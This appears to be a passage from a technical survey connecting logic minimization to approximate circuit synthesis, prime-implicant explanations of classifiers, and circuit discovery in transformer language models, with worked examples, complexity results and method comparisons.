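Designers set a limit on the error, called an error budget, and there are several ways to measure it:

- The error rate is the share of inputs on which at least one output bit is wrong.
- The mean error distance is the average of |exact − approximate|, with the outputs read as numbers.
- The worst-case error is the largest value of |exact − approximate| on any input.

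These measures can rank the same designs differently. The table compares Kulkarni and colleagues' block with two other ways of simplifying the exact block.

| Design | Error rate | Mean error distance | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 gives 7 | 1/16 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Lowest output bit always 0 | 4/16 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Highest output bit always 0 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 8 |

Fixing the lowest bit at 0 gives the smallest worst-case error but the highest error rate. It also turns 1 × 1 into 0, a relative error of 100 percent.

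The averages assume that all 16 inputs are equally likely. Meng, Mishchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Resubstitution-Based Approximate Logic Synthesis*, give the general formula, which weights the error on each input by that input's probability:

average error = Σ p(x) · D(x)

Here D(x) is the error on input x. Suppose each number is independently 3 with probability 1/2, and 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/6 each. The input 3 × 3 then occurs with probability 1/4, so the first design's mean error distance rises to 0.5. Both numbers are odd with probability 4/9, so the second design's mean error distance is 0.44, which is now lower than the first's. Each design's worst-case error stays the same as long as every input can occur.

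According to Scarabottolo and colleagues, the developers of one synthesis program object that real inputs are seldom uniformly distributed. Tolerance thresholds for model circuits have the same problem, because the average depends on which prompts are chosen.

### From error budget to don't-cares

*SALSA* (2012) introduced a way to simplify any circuit within an error budget using existing minimizers. The program builds a miter from the exact and approximate circuits, but replaces the usual comparison with a quality circuit that outputs 1 if the error is within the budget. An ordinary synthesis program then simplifies each output of the approximate circuit, treating an input as an observability don't-care if changing that output on that input wouldn't change the quality circuit's result.

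In an exact two-bit multiplier with a worst-case error budget of 2, changing the output bit worth 2 never exceeds the budget, so that bit is a don't-care on every input and the program can fix it at 0. The answer to 1 × 3 and 3 × 1 is then 1 instead of 3. The lowest bit has to stay at 1 on those two inputs, because changing it to 0 would raise the error to 3. It is free on all other inputs, so the program can fix it at 1 everywhere.

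Only the top two bits still need gates, and four gates are enough. The circuit is one gate smaller than Kulkarni and colleagues' block and has the same worst-case error, but it is wrong on 14 of the 16 inputs, which a worst-case budget allows because it doesn't limit how often errors occur.

Simplifying one output at a time would not find their block with this budget. Going from 1001 to 0111 flips three bits, and flipping either of the top two without the other exceeds the budget. In the three-gate network too, separate don't-care sets could not represent changes that are allowed only in combination.

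*SALSA* reports area reductions by a factor of 1.1 to 1.85 for tight budgets and 1.2 to 4.75 for relaxed ones.

*ALSRAC* (Meng, Qian and Mishchenko, 2020) combined approximation with resubstitution, which rebuilds a gate's function from other signals in the circuit. The later version by Meng, Mishchenko and colleagues simulates a few random inputs and treats as don't-cares all the signal combinations that don't appear. In their example, the program simulates five inputs, then tries to rebuild the gate w = (a + b)(b' + c') from b and c alone.

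| bc | w in the sample | True value of w | Replacement, b' + c' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | not seen | a | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | a | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The replacement uses one gate instead of five, and it is wrong when a and b are both 0, which is a quarter of all inputs. Half of these errors come from the declared don't-care, and the other half occur because the sample contained 01 only with a = 1. The program therefore estimates the changed circuit's total error and accepts the change only if that error is within the budget. With a budget for mean error distance, the 2024 version ran 400 times faster than an earlier leading method and produced circuits that were 20.9 percent smaller.

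### Proving the worst case and sampling the average

Random sampling estimates a circuit's average error well. With 10,000 random inputs, an estimated error rate of 1 percent has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, however many possible inputs the circuit has. But a sample can easily miss the worst case, just as random tests could easily have missed the Pentium's division error.

*Simulation-Guided Approximate Logic Synthesis Under the Maximum Error Constraint* (Meng, Qian and De Micheli, 2025) uses simulation only to reject changes to a circuit. The largest error in a sample of inputs is a lower bound on the worst-case error, so a change that exceeds the budget on the sample is invalid. For each remaining change, the program builds an error miter, which outputs 1 if the original and approximate circuits differ by more than the budget. If a SAT solver proves that this output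 is always 0, the change is safe. If the solver gives up, the program skips the change.

Allowing an error of at most 3 in an 8-bit multiplier, whose products go up to 65,025, reduced the area by 26 percent. Allowing an error of 84 in a 16-bit multiplier reduced the area by only 6 percent. The method handled circuits with up to 38,540 nodes but failed on the largest arithmetic circuit in the EPFL suite.

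Gupta, Golia and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Guarantees in Approximate Synthesis*, let the designer mark some requirements as hard and others as soft. Their program proves that the circuit meets the hard ones and counts exactly, over all inputs, how often it meets the soft ones. On circuits for arrays of routers, it usually cut the area by more than 20 percent. Not all of this reduction came from accepting errors, because for two routers the area fell by 34 percent with a measured accuracy of 1.000. The exact circuit used for comparison was therefore probably far from minimum.

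### Learning a circuit from examples

*Logic Synthesis Meets Machine Learning* (Rai, Neto and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules and results of a contest at the 2020 International Workshop on Logic and Synthesis (IWLS) that gave teams examples of each function instead of its full specification. For each of 100 functions, teams received 12,800 random examples, half for training and half for validation, and had to return an and-inverter graph of at most 5,000 nodes. The score was the average accuracy on another 6,400 hidden examples per function, and size only broke ties. The functions included single output bits of adders, multipliers and square-root circuits, pieces of control logic, and image classification tasks.

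A minimizer treats every input outside the training examples as a don't-care, but the contest scored circuits on their outputs for those inputs. *Logic Synthesis for Generalization and Learning Addition*, by Miyasaka, Zhang and colleagues, draws the same distinction between learning from samples and synthesis with external don't-cares. In *OPTDTALS* (2024), exact synthesis of the contest's training examples with ABC produced huge, overfitted circuits, which matched the training examples but predicted new ones poorly.

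Most of the ten teams tried several methods and kept the best result for each function. Many used decision trees, which test one input at a time, or random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. These are seven of the ten results:

| Team | Main methods | Test accuracy | Average AND gates | Validation accuracy minus test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ESPRESSO, lookup tables, random forests, matching known functions | 88.69% | 2,518 | 1.86 |
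| 7 | Decision trees, boosted trees, matching known functions | 87.50% | 1,168 | 0.05 |
| 8 | Neural networks, decision trees, random forests | 87.32% | 1,294 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Decision trees and neural networks combined | 87.25% | 1,550 | 5.76 |
| 2 | Decision trees and rule lists | 85.95% | 732 | 8.70 |
| 10 | Decision trees at most eight levels deep | 80.25% | 140 | 3.86 |
| 6 | Randomly connected lookup tables | 62.40% | 356 | 0.88 |

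Team 10 came within nine percentage points of the winner's accuracy with about one eighteenth as many gates. Rai and colleagues also combined the best circuits from all the teams into a collection that reached 91.0 percent accuracy with an average of 1,141 gates, or 89.9 percent with 537. Gaining about one percentage point therefore roughly doubled the average size. They could choose these circuits only because they had every team's test results, so the collection's results overstate what a single contestant could have achieved.

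Small size didn't guarantee good generalization. Team 2's circuits were smaller than Team 7's, but their accuracy fell much further from the validation examples to the test examples. Team 6's accuracy fell only a little because its circuits did poorly on both.

Team 1 said its most important method was matching the examples against standard functions. Its learning methods had all scored near 50 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, on many of the adders, multipliers and square-root circuits. The team recognized these functions because the input bits were in their usual order, although the organizers had tried to discourage this kind of reverse engineering.

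Input order also helped the third-place team's decision tree, which learned the second-highest bit of an adder with over 90 percent accuracy. When Team 1 shuffled the inputs of the smallest adder, the tree's accuracy fell to 59 percent. So the contest's average scores partly measure how well the teams guessed where the functions came from.

### Approximate synthesis in 2026

*GTAC* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates approximate circuits with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The transformer builds a small circuit one gate or input at a time, and before each step the program blocks any choice that would exceed the allowed error rate. The program first divides larger circuits into pieces. It checks every input combination when there are few inputs and a random sample when there are many, so it can only estimate the error rate of larger pieces. Its circuits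 took up 6.5 percent less area than those made by traditional methods, and it ran 4.3 times faster.

Most other programs make small changes to an exact circuit, so their results depend on the circuit they start from. In *E-ALS*, Sun, Mu and colleagues (2026) ran one program on many circuits that compute the same function. For one benchmark, the average final area differed by up to 42.77 percent between starting circuits. Repeated runs from the same circuit varied by up to 19.97 percent, so chance explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

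The smallest exact circuit was often a poor starting point for approximation. On another benchmark, it ranked 35th of 37 after approximation. Sun and colleagues' program therefore searches through equivalent circuits, using a quick simulated approximation to estimate how small each could become. The search reduced the final area by a further 3.2 percentage points under a worst-case limit on the number of wrong output bits, and by 7.0 points under a worst-case limit on numerical error.

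These programs measure errors at the outputs of the circuit they are simplifying. *Integrating Approximate Logic Synthesis into Approximate High-Level Synthesis* (2026) points out that existing estimates don't account for the effect of placing that circuit in a larger design. Later stages may mask an error or amplify it, so an error budget for one multiplier doesn't by itself limit the error in the finished image.

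## Prime implicants as explanations of classifiers

A classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer based on yes-or-no features computes a Boolean function, so prime implicants can explain its decisions. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) applied this idea to classifiers that calculate a probability and answer yes if it reaches a threshold. They converted each classifier into a decision diagram that gives the same answer as the classifier for every input.

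One example is a classifier that decides university admissions. Its features are work experience (w), applying for the first time (f), passing the entrance exam (e) and good grades (g), and it admits an applicant when wg + wfe + feg is 1. If an applicant has all four, each of the three terms explains the decision. For example, w and g together guarantee admission whatever the other two features are. Rejections are explained by prime implicants of the negated function. An experienced first-time applicant who failed the exam and has poor grades is rejected because of e'g' (neither an exam pass nor good grades).

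A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a set of feature values that forces a decision. A prime reason stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, and a minimum reason has the fewest features possible. In the example, wfe is prime but not minimum, because wg is shorter.

To list the prime reasons, Shih and colleagues used an algorithm that Olivier Coudert and Jean Christophe Madre published in 1993. It splits the function on one variable at a time. The prime implicants that don't mention the variable come from the AND of the two halves, and the others come from each half separately. To explain a single decision, the program can skip any cube that conflicts with the input.

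Shih and colleagues also explained a classifier that predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Its decision for one Republican had 30 prime reasons, and even the two shortest contained nine votes each. The classifier's diagram had only 630 nodes, but such diagrams can grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Deleting features one at a time

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) presents an algorithm that doesn't build a diagram. It starts with all the feature values of the input, which are always a sufficient reason, and tries to remove each feature once. For each feature, a solver looks for an input that matches the other remaining values but gets a different decision. The algorithm removes the feature only if there is no such input. ESPRESSO's expand step drops literals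 on the same condition.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a job (j) and a high salary (h), or a job, a clean credit record (c) and savings (s). The rule is jh + jcs. This is how the algorithm explains the approval of someone with all four, starting with the salary:

| Feature tested | Could the bank now reject the applicant? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High salary | No, because j, c and s are still fixed | Remove |
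| Job | Yes, if the applicant has no job | Keep |
| Clean record | Yes, with neither a high salary nor a clean record | Keep |
| Savings | Yes, with neither a high salary nor savings | Keep |

The result is jcs. If the algorithm tests the credit record and savings first, it removes both and then has to keep the job and the salary, so the result is jh. Both are prime reasons, but an applicant might draw different conclusions from them.

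The order also matters for images. To explain how a network distinguishes handwritten digits, Ignatiev and colleagues removed pixels from the top left to the bottom right. The resulting reasons were logically correct, but they consisted mainly of pixels from the bottom of the image and gave little idea of why the network recognized the digit. When they removed pixels far from the centre first, the reasons contained pixels nearer the middle.

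A second algorithm finds a minimum reason by collecting counterexamples. If changing only the job can lead to a rejection, every sufficient reason must include j. If changing the salary and credit record together can do so, every reason must include h or c. The same holds for h or s. These conditions form a product like the one in Petrick's method:

j(h + c)(h + s) = jh + jcs

The algorithm finds the conditions as it runs. At each step it proposes the smallest set that meets the conditions found so far, and the solver either confirms that this set is sufficient or returns a counterexample that adds another condition. A confirmed set is a minimum reason, because every sufficient reason has to meet the same conditions, so none can be smaller. In the worst case, though, the number of solver calls grows exponentially.

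### How hard explanations are to find

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of classifier. The linear models add up weights and compare the total with a threshold. The decision diagrams, which include decision trees, test each variable at most once on any path. The neural networks can have any number of layers.

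| Question about one decision | Linear models | Decision diagrams | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
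| With these features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | #P-complete | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has short evidence. Here, that evidence is an input that gets a different decision. #P is a class of counting problems, and theorists believe its hardest problems are harder than those in Σ₂ᵖ.

The first row of the table also determines how hard it is to find a prime reason, because deletion makes one such check per feature. For linear models and decision diagrams, this takes polynomial time. Finding a minimum reason for a neural network is as hard as minimizing a formula, because a network can simulate any logic circuit.

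A smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for a linear model because its features can be ranked. Suppose an applicant's score is 3 points above the bank's threshold, and changing each of four features would lower it by 3, 2, 1 and 1 points. If the first two features are fixed, changing the others can lower the score by at most 2 points, so those two are a sufficient reason. No single feature is enough. Deletion in the wrong order would free the 3-point feature first and then have to keep the other three.

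Barceló and colleagues treat a type of model as more interpretable if these questions are easier to answer for it, but they don't claim this is the right definition of interpretability. A computer can quickly find a minimum reason for a linear model's decision, but that reason can still be far too long for a person to use.

### Probably sufficient reasons

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example of a linear model with 1,000 features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1 each, and the threshold is 1,250. If every feature is 1, a sufficient reason needs the first feature and 250 others. But if the other features take random values, fixing only the first preserves the decision with probability at least 0.999999.

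Accepting a small chance of a different decision can therefore make an explanation much shorter. But that chance depends on how the free features vary. In this example they are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If all 999 always had the same value, with 0 and 1 equally likely, fixing the first feature would preserve the decision only half the time.

Finding a probably sufficient reason is often harder than finding a certain one. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for classifiers described as logic circuits, deciding whether a probably sufficient set of at most a given size exists is complete for NP^PP. This class combines a search over sets with a count of the inputs that give each answer. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest,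 for d features and any α > 0.

Even deletion becomes unreliable when the decision only has to stay the same with a given probability. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a classifier that has three binary features and returns 0 when exactly two of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the input is 111 and the required probability is at least 62.5 percent. Freeing any one feature leaves two possible inputs with different decisions, so the probability falls to 50 percent and deletion stops with all three features still fixed. But if all three are free, five of the eight inputs give 1, which is exactly 62.5 percent, so the empty set is enough.

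Adding a feature to a reason that guarantees the classifier's output always leaves it sufficient, but adding one to a reason that only makes the output probable can leave it insufficient. Arenas and colleagues prove that if the required probability can be below 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an irreducible reason, even for decision trees, unless P = NP. For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues found an efficient method that adds features in order of weight and estimates the probability by sampling. It allows slight deviations from the required probability, on the assumption that a customer won't care whether an explanation holds for 95 percent of similar applicants or 94.9997 percent.

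Deletion works again if the explanation covers the whole classifier instead of one decision. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) average the probability over all inputs and prove that fixing another feature never lowers this average. For the three-feature classifier, the average is about 53 percent with nothing fixed, 56 percent with one feature fixed, 62.5 percent with two and 100 percent with three. Deletion can then find an irreducible set in polynomial time for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, if the probabilities come from a fixed data set. This set shows which features matter on average, which may not help an applicant who wants to know why the bank rejected them.

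### Inputs that cannot occur

In the loan example, the reason jh includes the job only because the solver's inputs included an applicant with a high salary and no job. If salary means pay from a job, no such applicant exists. Excluding that input makes h a sufficient reason alone, while jcs stays the same. Excluded inputs are don't-cares, and they can never lengthen the minimum reason, because every set that was sufficient before remains sufficient.

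The shorter explanation is only as reliable as the assumption behind it, as with a circuit's external don't-cares. If a clerk enters a salary but leaves the job field empty, the bank's program will reject an applicant even though h was supposed to be enough for approval.

For images, nobody can list all the excluded inputs. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) consider a classifier that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1. A set of pixels may determine the output for every image of a 0 or a 1, yet fail as an explanation because filling in the other pixels with part of a cat changes the output. The explanation then has to include more pixels to account for images the classifier was not meant for. A common remedy is to train a second model to recognize ordinary inputs, and to ignore any input it rejects when computing the explanation.

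This can make explanations harder to find. If the second model is a neural network, finding a minimum reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for a linear classifier, though it takes only polynomial time without the second model. The solver has to handle both models, and recognizing ordinary images may take a much more complex model than telling 0 from 1. Amir and colleagues also cite work by Cooper and colleagues on the complexity of sufficient reasons when logical constraints, such as "a high salary implies a job", define the allowed inputs.

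*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) tests how many of 16 image blocks a decision tree that classifies digits needs to keep all its decisions unchanged, and how that number depends on which inputs are allowed. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 blocks were enough. When every combination of block values was allowed, about 4.3 billion inputs, the tree needed 15. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two inputs that get different decisions but would look the same without that block.

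Excluding some input combinations can also leave more than one smallest set of features that preserves all the decisions. For example, if two features always have equal values and the decision depends on them, either can replace the other. When all combinations are allowed, there is only one smallest set. Simas proves that checking whether a single feature can be removed is coNP-complete for a classifier given as a circuit, and that choosing a set within a size limit becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete when some combinations are excluded.

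### Explaining neural networks in practice

In 2018 Ignatiev and colleagues tested their two algorithms on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The table gives averages per decision for some of their data sets, using the faster of two solvers.

| Data set | Features | Features in a prime reason | Seconds | Features in a minimum reason | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 0.20 | 4.86 | 0.41 |
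| Congressional votes | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 | 9.39 | 2.89 |
| Back pain | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 | not finished | |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | about 501 | 52.86 | not finished | |

They concluded that prime reasons are usually only slightly longer than minimum ones and therefore the better choice. On the votes data, though, deletion kept 32 percent more features than necessary. A single pass of deletions can't undo a poor choice, as ESPRESSO can with its reduce step. For the digits, even a correct prime reason was long, with about 64 percent of the pixels.

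Later methods often use neural-network verifiers, programs that prove that no input in a given region produces a particular output. These methods usually let the free features vary only within a small distance of their original values. This makes reasons easier to find, but the guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026), even methods for finding prime reasons remain limited to relatively small networks, because they need one verifier query per feature.

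Their own method works for neural additive models, which compute a score for each feature with a separate small network and add up the scores. The method first calculates how far changing each feature could push the total towards the opposite decision. It then ranks the features and uses binary search to find how many of the top ones it has to fix, as in the points example. With 784 features, the search takes about ten queries instead of 784, not counting the work of ranking. The result is a minimum reason, and the method found it faster than earlier algorithms found prime reasons.

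The range of possible inputs affects the difficulty here too. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that a program can find a minimum reason for an additive model in polynomial time if each feature has a small fixed set of values, because it can try every value of each feature. If the features are continuous and the components are neural networks, the problem is coNP-hard.

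*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) trains a network to explain its own predictions by adding a second output that selects the features for the explanation. During training, the network processes each input again with the unselected features replaced, and is penalized if its prediction changes or it selects too many features. On image and language tasks, this produced short explanations much faster than methods applied after training, with similar prediction accuracy.

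These explanations come without a proof. In the strictest version, training includes a search for nearby changes that alter the prediction, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. In the weakest version, the other features take one fixed value, such as a special token that marks a missing word, so the explanation holds only for that replacement. Even in this version, finding the smallest such set of features is NP-complete.

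### Reasons and internal mechanism

A sufficient reason describes how a decision depends on the input, but not how the classifier computes it. For example, the ring's two minimum covers correspond to different logic circuits. On input 000, one circuit relies on a gate for a'b' and the other on a gate for a'c', but both terms are prime reasons for the decision in either circuit.

Two neural networks with the same outputs have the same sufficient reasons, even if their internal components differ. This may not matter to a rejected loan applicant, because the decision depends only on the classifier's output. But an engineer who wants to repair the network, or predict the effect of removing a neuron, needs to examine its components.

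## Finding circuits inside language models

Researchers who study a language model's components often look for a small subgraph of the model that reproduces a particular behaviour. They call this search circuit discovery.

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP. Every component reads the sum of the earlier components' outputs and adds its own, so one can draw the model as a graph with edges from each component to later ones. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and about 32,000 edges. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts over 79,000 edges in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Code Llama-13B has 3.88 million edges.

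The researcher chooses a task and writes pairs of prompts. The second prompt of each pair, the corrupted one, changes a detail so that a different answer is correct. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, state the problem as

minimize the average of D(G(x), C(x, x*)), with |C| ≤ (1 − s)|G|

G is the full set of edges, C is the set of edges in the model circuit, x is a prompt, x* is its corrupted version and s is the required sparsity. D measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. Edges in C carry the signals computed in the current run, and all other edges carry their values from the corrupted prompt.

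### The indirect-object circuit and ACDC

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes, including "name movers", which help produce the right name. They judged the circuit by three criteria:

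- Faithfulness: the circuit performs the task about as well as the full model.
- Completeness: the circuit and the full model still behave alike after the same components are removed from both.
- Minimality: each component makes a difference, at least once some other components of the circuit are gone.

This kind of minimality is weaker than irredundancy. If two heads can replace each other, an irredundant circuit keeps only one. Wang and colleagues' minimality test accepts both, because each matters once the other is removed, and their completeness criterion requires both. The three criteria supported their circuit but also exposed gaps in it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets only about 80 percent of these prompts right, so a faithful circuit should reproduce its mistakes too.

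*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Conmy and colleagues, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works back from the output. For each edge, it substitutes the corrupted value and removes the edge permanently if the output changes by less than a threshold. On a task that requires GPT-2 small to name a later year than the one in the prompt, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. The algorithm tests every edge separately, which is too slow for models with billions of parameters.

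### Faster searches and larger models

Attribution patching replaces these separate tests with an estimate. Its score for an edge is

(corrupted value − clean value) × (gradient of the output measure)

The gradient describes how the output responds to a very small change in the edge's value. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model are enough to score every edge, and the researcher keeps the k edges with the highest scores. The estimate can be wrong if the response isn't linear, and it doesn't account for how one edge's effect depends on which others are present.

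Bhaskar and colleagues' edge pruning gives each edge a mask z between 0 and 1. The edge carries z times its clean value plus (1 − z) times its corrupted value. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, balancing faithfulness against the number of edges. Each mask is then rounded to 0 or 1. In GPT-2, edge pruning found circuits with less than half as many edges as the circuits earlier methods found at the same faithfulness. On a task with Boolean expressions, it kept about 1,550 of the edges in Code Llama-13B, or 0.04 percent. Bhaskar and colleagues could explain only parts of that circuit.

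An attribution graph explains a model's response to a single prompt. It replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP using features that are mostly inactive and often easier to interpret than neurons. An error term makes up the difference between their outputs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the resulting model behaves identically to the original only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. The method also freezes the attention patterns, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. That study kept at most the 7,500 most influential features, then pruned the graph for display. Human experts derived the final circuit from the graph in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which used Gemma-3-4B.

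Another approach is to train a model that is easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao and colleagues, describes models in which training forces most weights to zero. Their circuits for simple tasks were about one sixteenth the size of those in dense models with similar training loss. Removing a circuit severely impaired the model's performance on that task, even with the rest of the network intact. These are specially trained models, but the paper also describes linear maps, called bridges, trained to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, though the same weight can contribute to several circuits.

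*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) introduced JuntaLearner, which patches sets of attention heads together instead of one head at a time. It learns which heads to include by starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. It scored about as well as exact patching of each head and better on average than attribution patching. It was several times faster than exact patching on Llama-3.1-8B, but two to eight times slower on smaller models.

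*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that needs no patching. It records activations and uses sparse linear regression to find which earlier components predict each later one. On a benchmark with known circuits, it was about as accurate as attribution patching and used less compute. But regression finds statistical dependence, which doesn't establish what removing a component would do.

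| Method | Largest example given here | What it returns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | GPT-2 small | 68 of 32,000 edges | One test per edge |
| Attribution patching | GPT-2 small | The k edges with the highest scores | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair |
| Edge pruning | Code Llama-13B | About 1,550 of 3.88 million edges | Training a mask for every edge |
| JuntaLearner | Llama-3.1-8B | A ranking of attention heads | 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, against 97 for exact patching |
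| CircuitLasso | Models of up to 9 billion parameters | A graph of dependencies | One forward pass per prompt, then regression |

### Which searches are provably hard

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard it is to find circuits in MLPs, treating each neuron as a separate component. Transformers contain MLPs, so the results also matter for finding circuits of neurons in language models.

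| Question | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Can some k neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing some k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching some k neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
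| Which neurons form a working circuit with at least one known indispensable neuron? | Polynomial time | Open |

The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem resembles another problem of the same complexity, deciding whether k of a formula's terms are enough to represent the same function. The circuit-finding problems stay hard even for networks with few layers. A program can at least translate the NP-complete ones into a form that a SAT solver accepts.

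Approximate answers are also hard to find. For the first three questions, Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or bring the ratio of its answer's size to the minimum arbitrarily close to 1. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may use randomness or sometimes fail. Their result on ratios is weaker than Dick and Umans's theorem for formulas, which rules out approximation even to within very large factors.

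The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which takes little computation to find. Suppose a program removes neurons one at a time, in any order. The full network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't, so some removal must break the behaviour. The circuit just before that removal works and needs the neuron about to be removed, though all its other neurons could be superfluous. They argue that ACDC is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to solve the hard problems in general.

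They list as an open problem whether a program can efficiently find a circuit, of any size, with no superfluous neurons. One deletion pass is enough to find a minimal sufficient reason for a classifier's output, because adding a feature value never makes a sufficient reason insufficient. But adding a neuron to a working circuit can break it, so one pass may not be enough for circuits.

### Deletion without rewriting

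ACDC most resembles a simple version of ESPRESSO's irredundant step, which deletes cubes that a cover can do without. An indispensable cube stays indispensable no matter how many other cubes the program deletes. But when components can cancel each other out, an indispensable component can become removable once another is gone. Suppose component p adds 0.6 to the output, q subtracts 0.3, and a program tests each component once, starting with p, with a tolerance of 0.5. Removing p alone exceeds the tolerance, so the program keeps it. It then removes q, which raises the output by 0.3. Removing p would now leave the output only 0.3 below its original value, but the program doesn't test p again.

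The order of the tests also affects which circuit ACDC finds. ACDC normally visits the heads in a layer in numerical order, which is arbitrary. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shuffled this order on the indirect-object task while keeping the threshold fixed. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, and 608 appeared in at least one.

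ESPRESSO can move from a poor cover to a better one by shrinking some cubes and expanding them in other directions, which creates new cubes. Circuit discovery can't freely create parts because it has to describe how an existing model works. A smaller network with the same outputs would be a good result for a chip designer, but it wouldn't explain the original model. Circuit discovery is therefore more like choosing rows from a fixed chart of prime implicants.

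Even on a fixed chart, a search can exchange parts, such as replacing two chosen rows with one it had rejected. ACDC can't do this because it never restores an edge. Edge pruning can lower an edge's mask and raise it again before the final rounding. JuntaLearner keeps sampling different sets, so a head that scored poorly early can return. But it takes all its circuits from one ranking, so its circuit of three heads always lies inside its circuit of four. By contrast, the ring's irredundant cover of four cubes contains neither of the minimum covers of three.

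None of these methods has an explicit reduce step, which would weaken parts of a working circuit so that the search could find a different one. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, repeatedly expands and prunes an attribution graph. Its expansion step adds earlier features that influence the target, so it differs from both expand and reduce in ESPRESSO. Transcoders come closer to rewriting because they replace MLPs with new parts, but they match the original model only when the error terms are included.

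Chen, Jin and colleagues designed a method to find different circuits, not smaller ones. It searches again with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. But on the indirect-object task, its circuits averaged 929 edges, compared with 987 for those from ordinary random restarts, at nearly the same accuracy. So at least some of the ordinary runs did not find the smallest circuit available at about that accuracy.

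### Prompts as an undeclared care set

A chip designer has to declare don't-cares explicitly. In circuit discovery, the researcher sets them implicitly by choosing prompts. The search is designed to preserve the model's behaviour on those prompts, and the circuit may do anything on other text. A circuit for "addition" may work only for numbers of the lengths the researcher chose.

Sun studied how Gemma-2-2B adds numbers of one to eight digits, scoring the importance of every edge for each of the 64 combinations of lengths instead of extracting one circuit. With a rank correlation threshold of 0.6, the combinations formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. With a looser threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations formed one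 group, so some components seem to matter for addition in general.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits found by attribution patching on variants of the indirect-object task. A GPT-2 circuit found on sentences about two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on that kind of sentence and −0.62 on sentences about three people. A circuit found on prompts with filler text did better on the plain two-person sentences, scoring 0.33, so the low scores seem to reflect the search method as well as the change of prompts.

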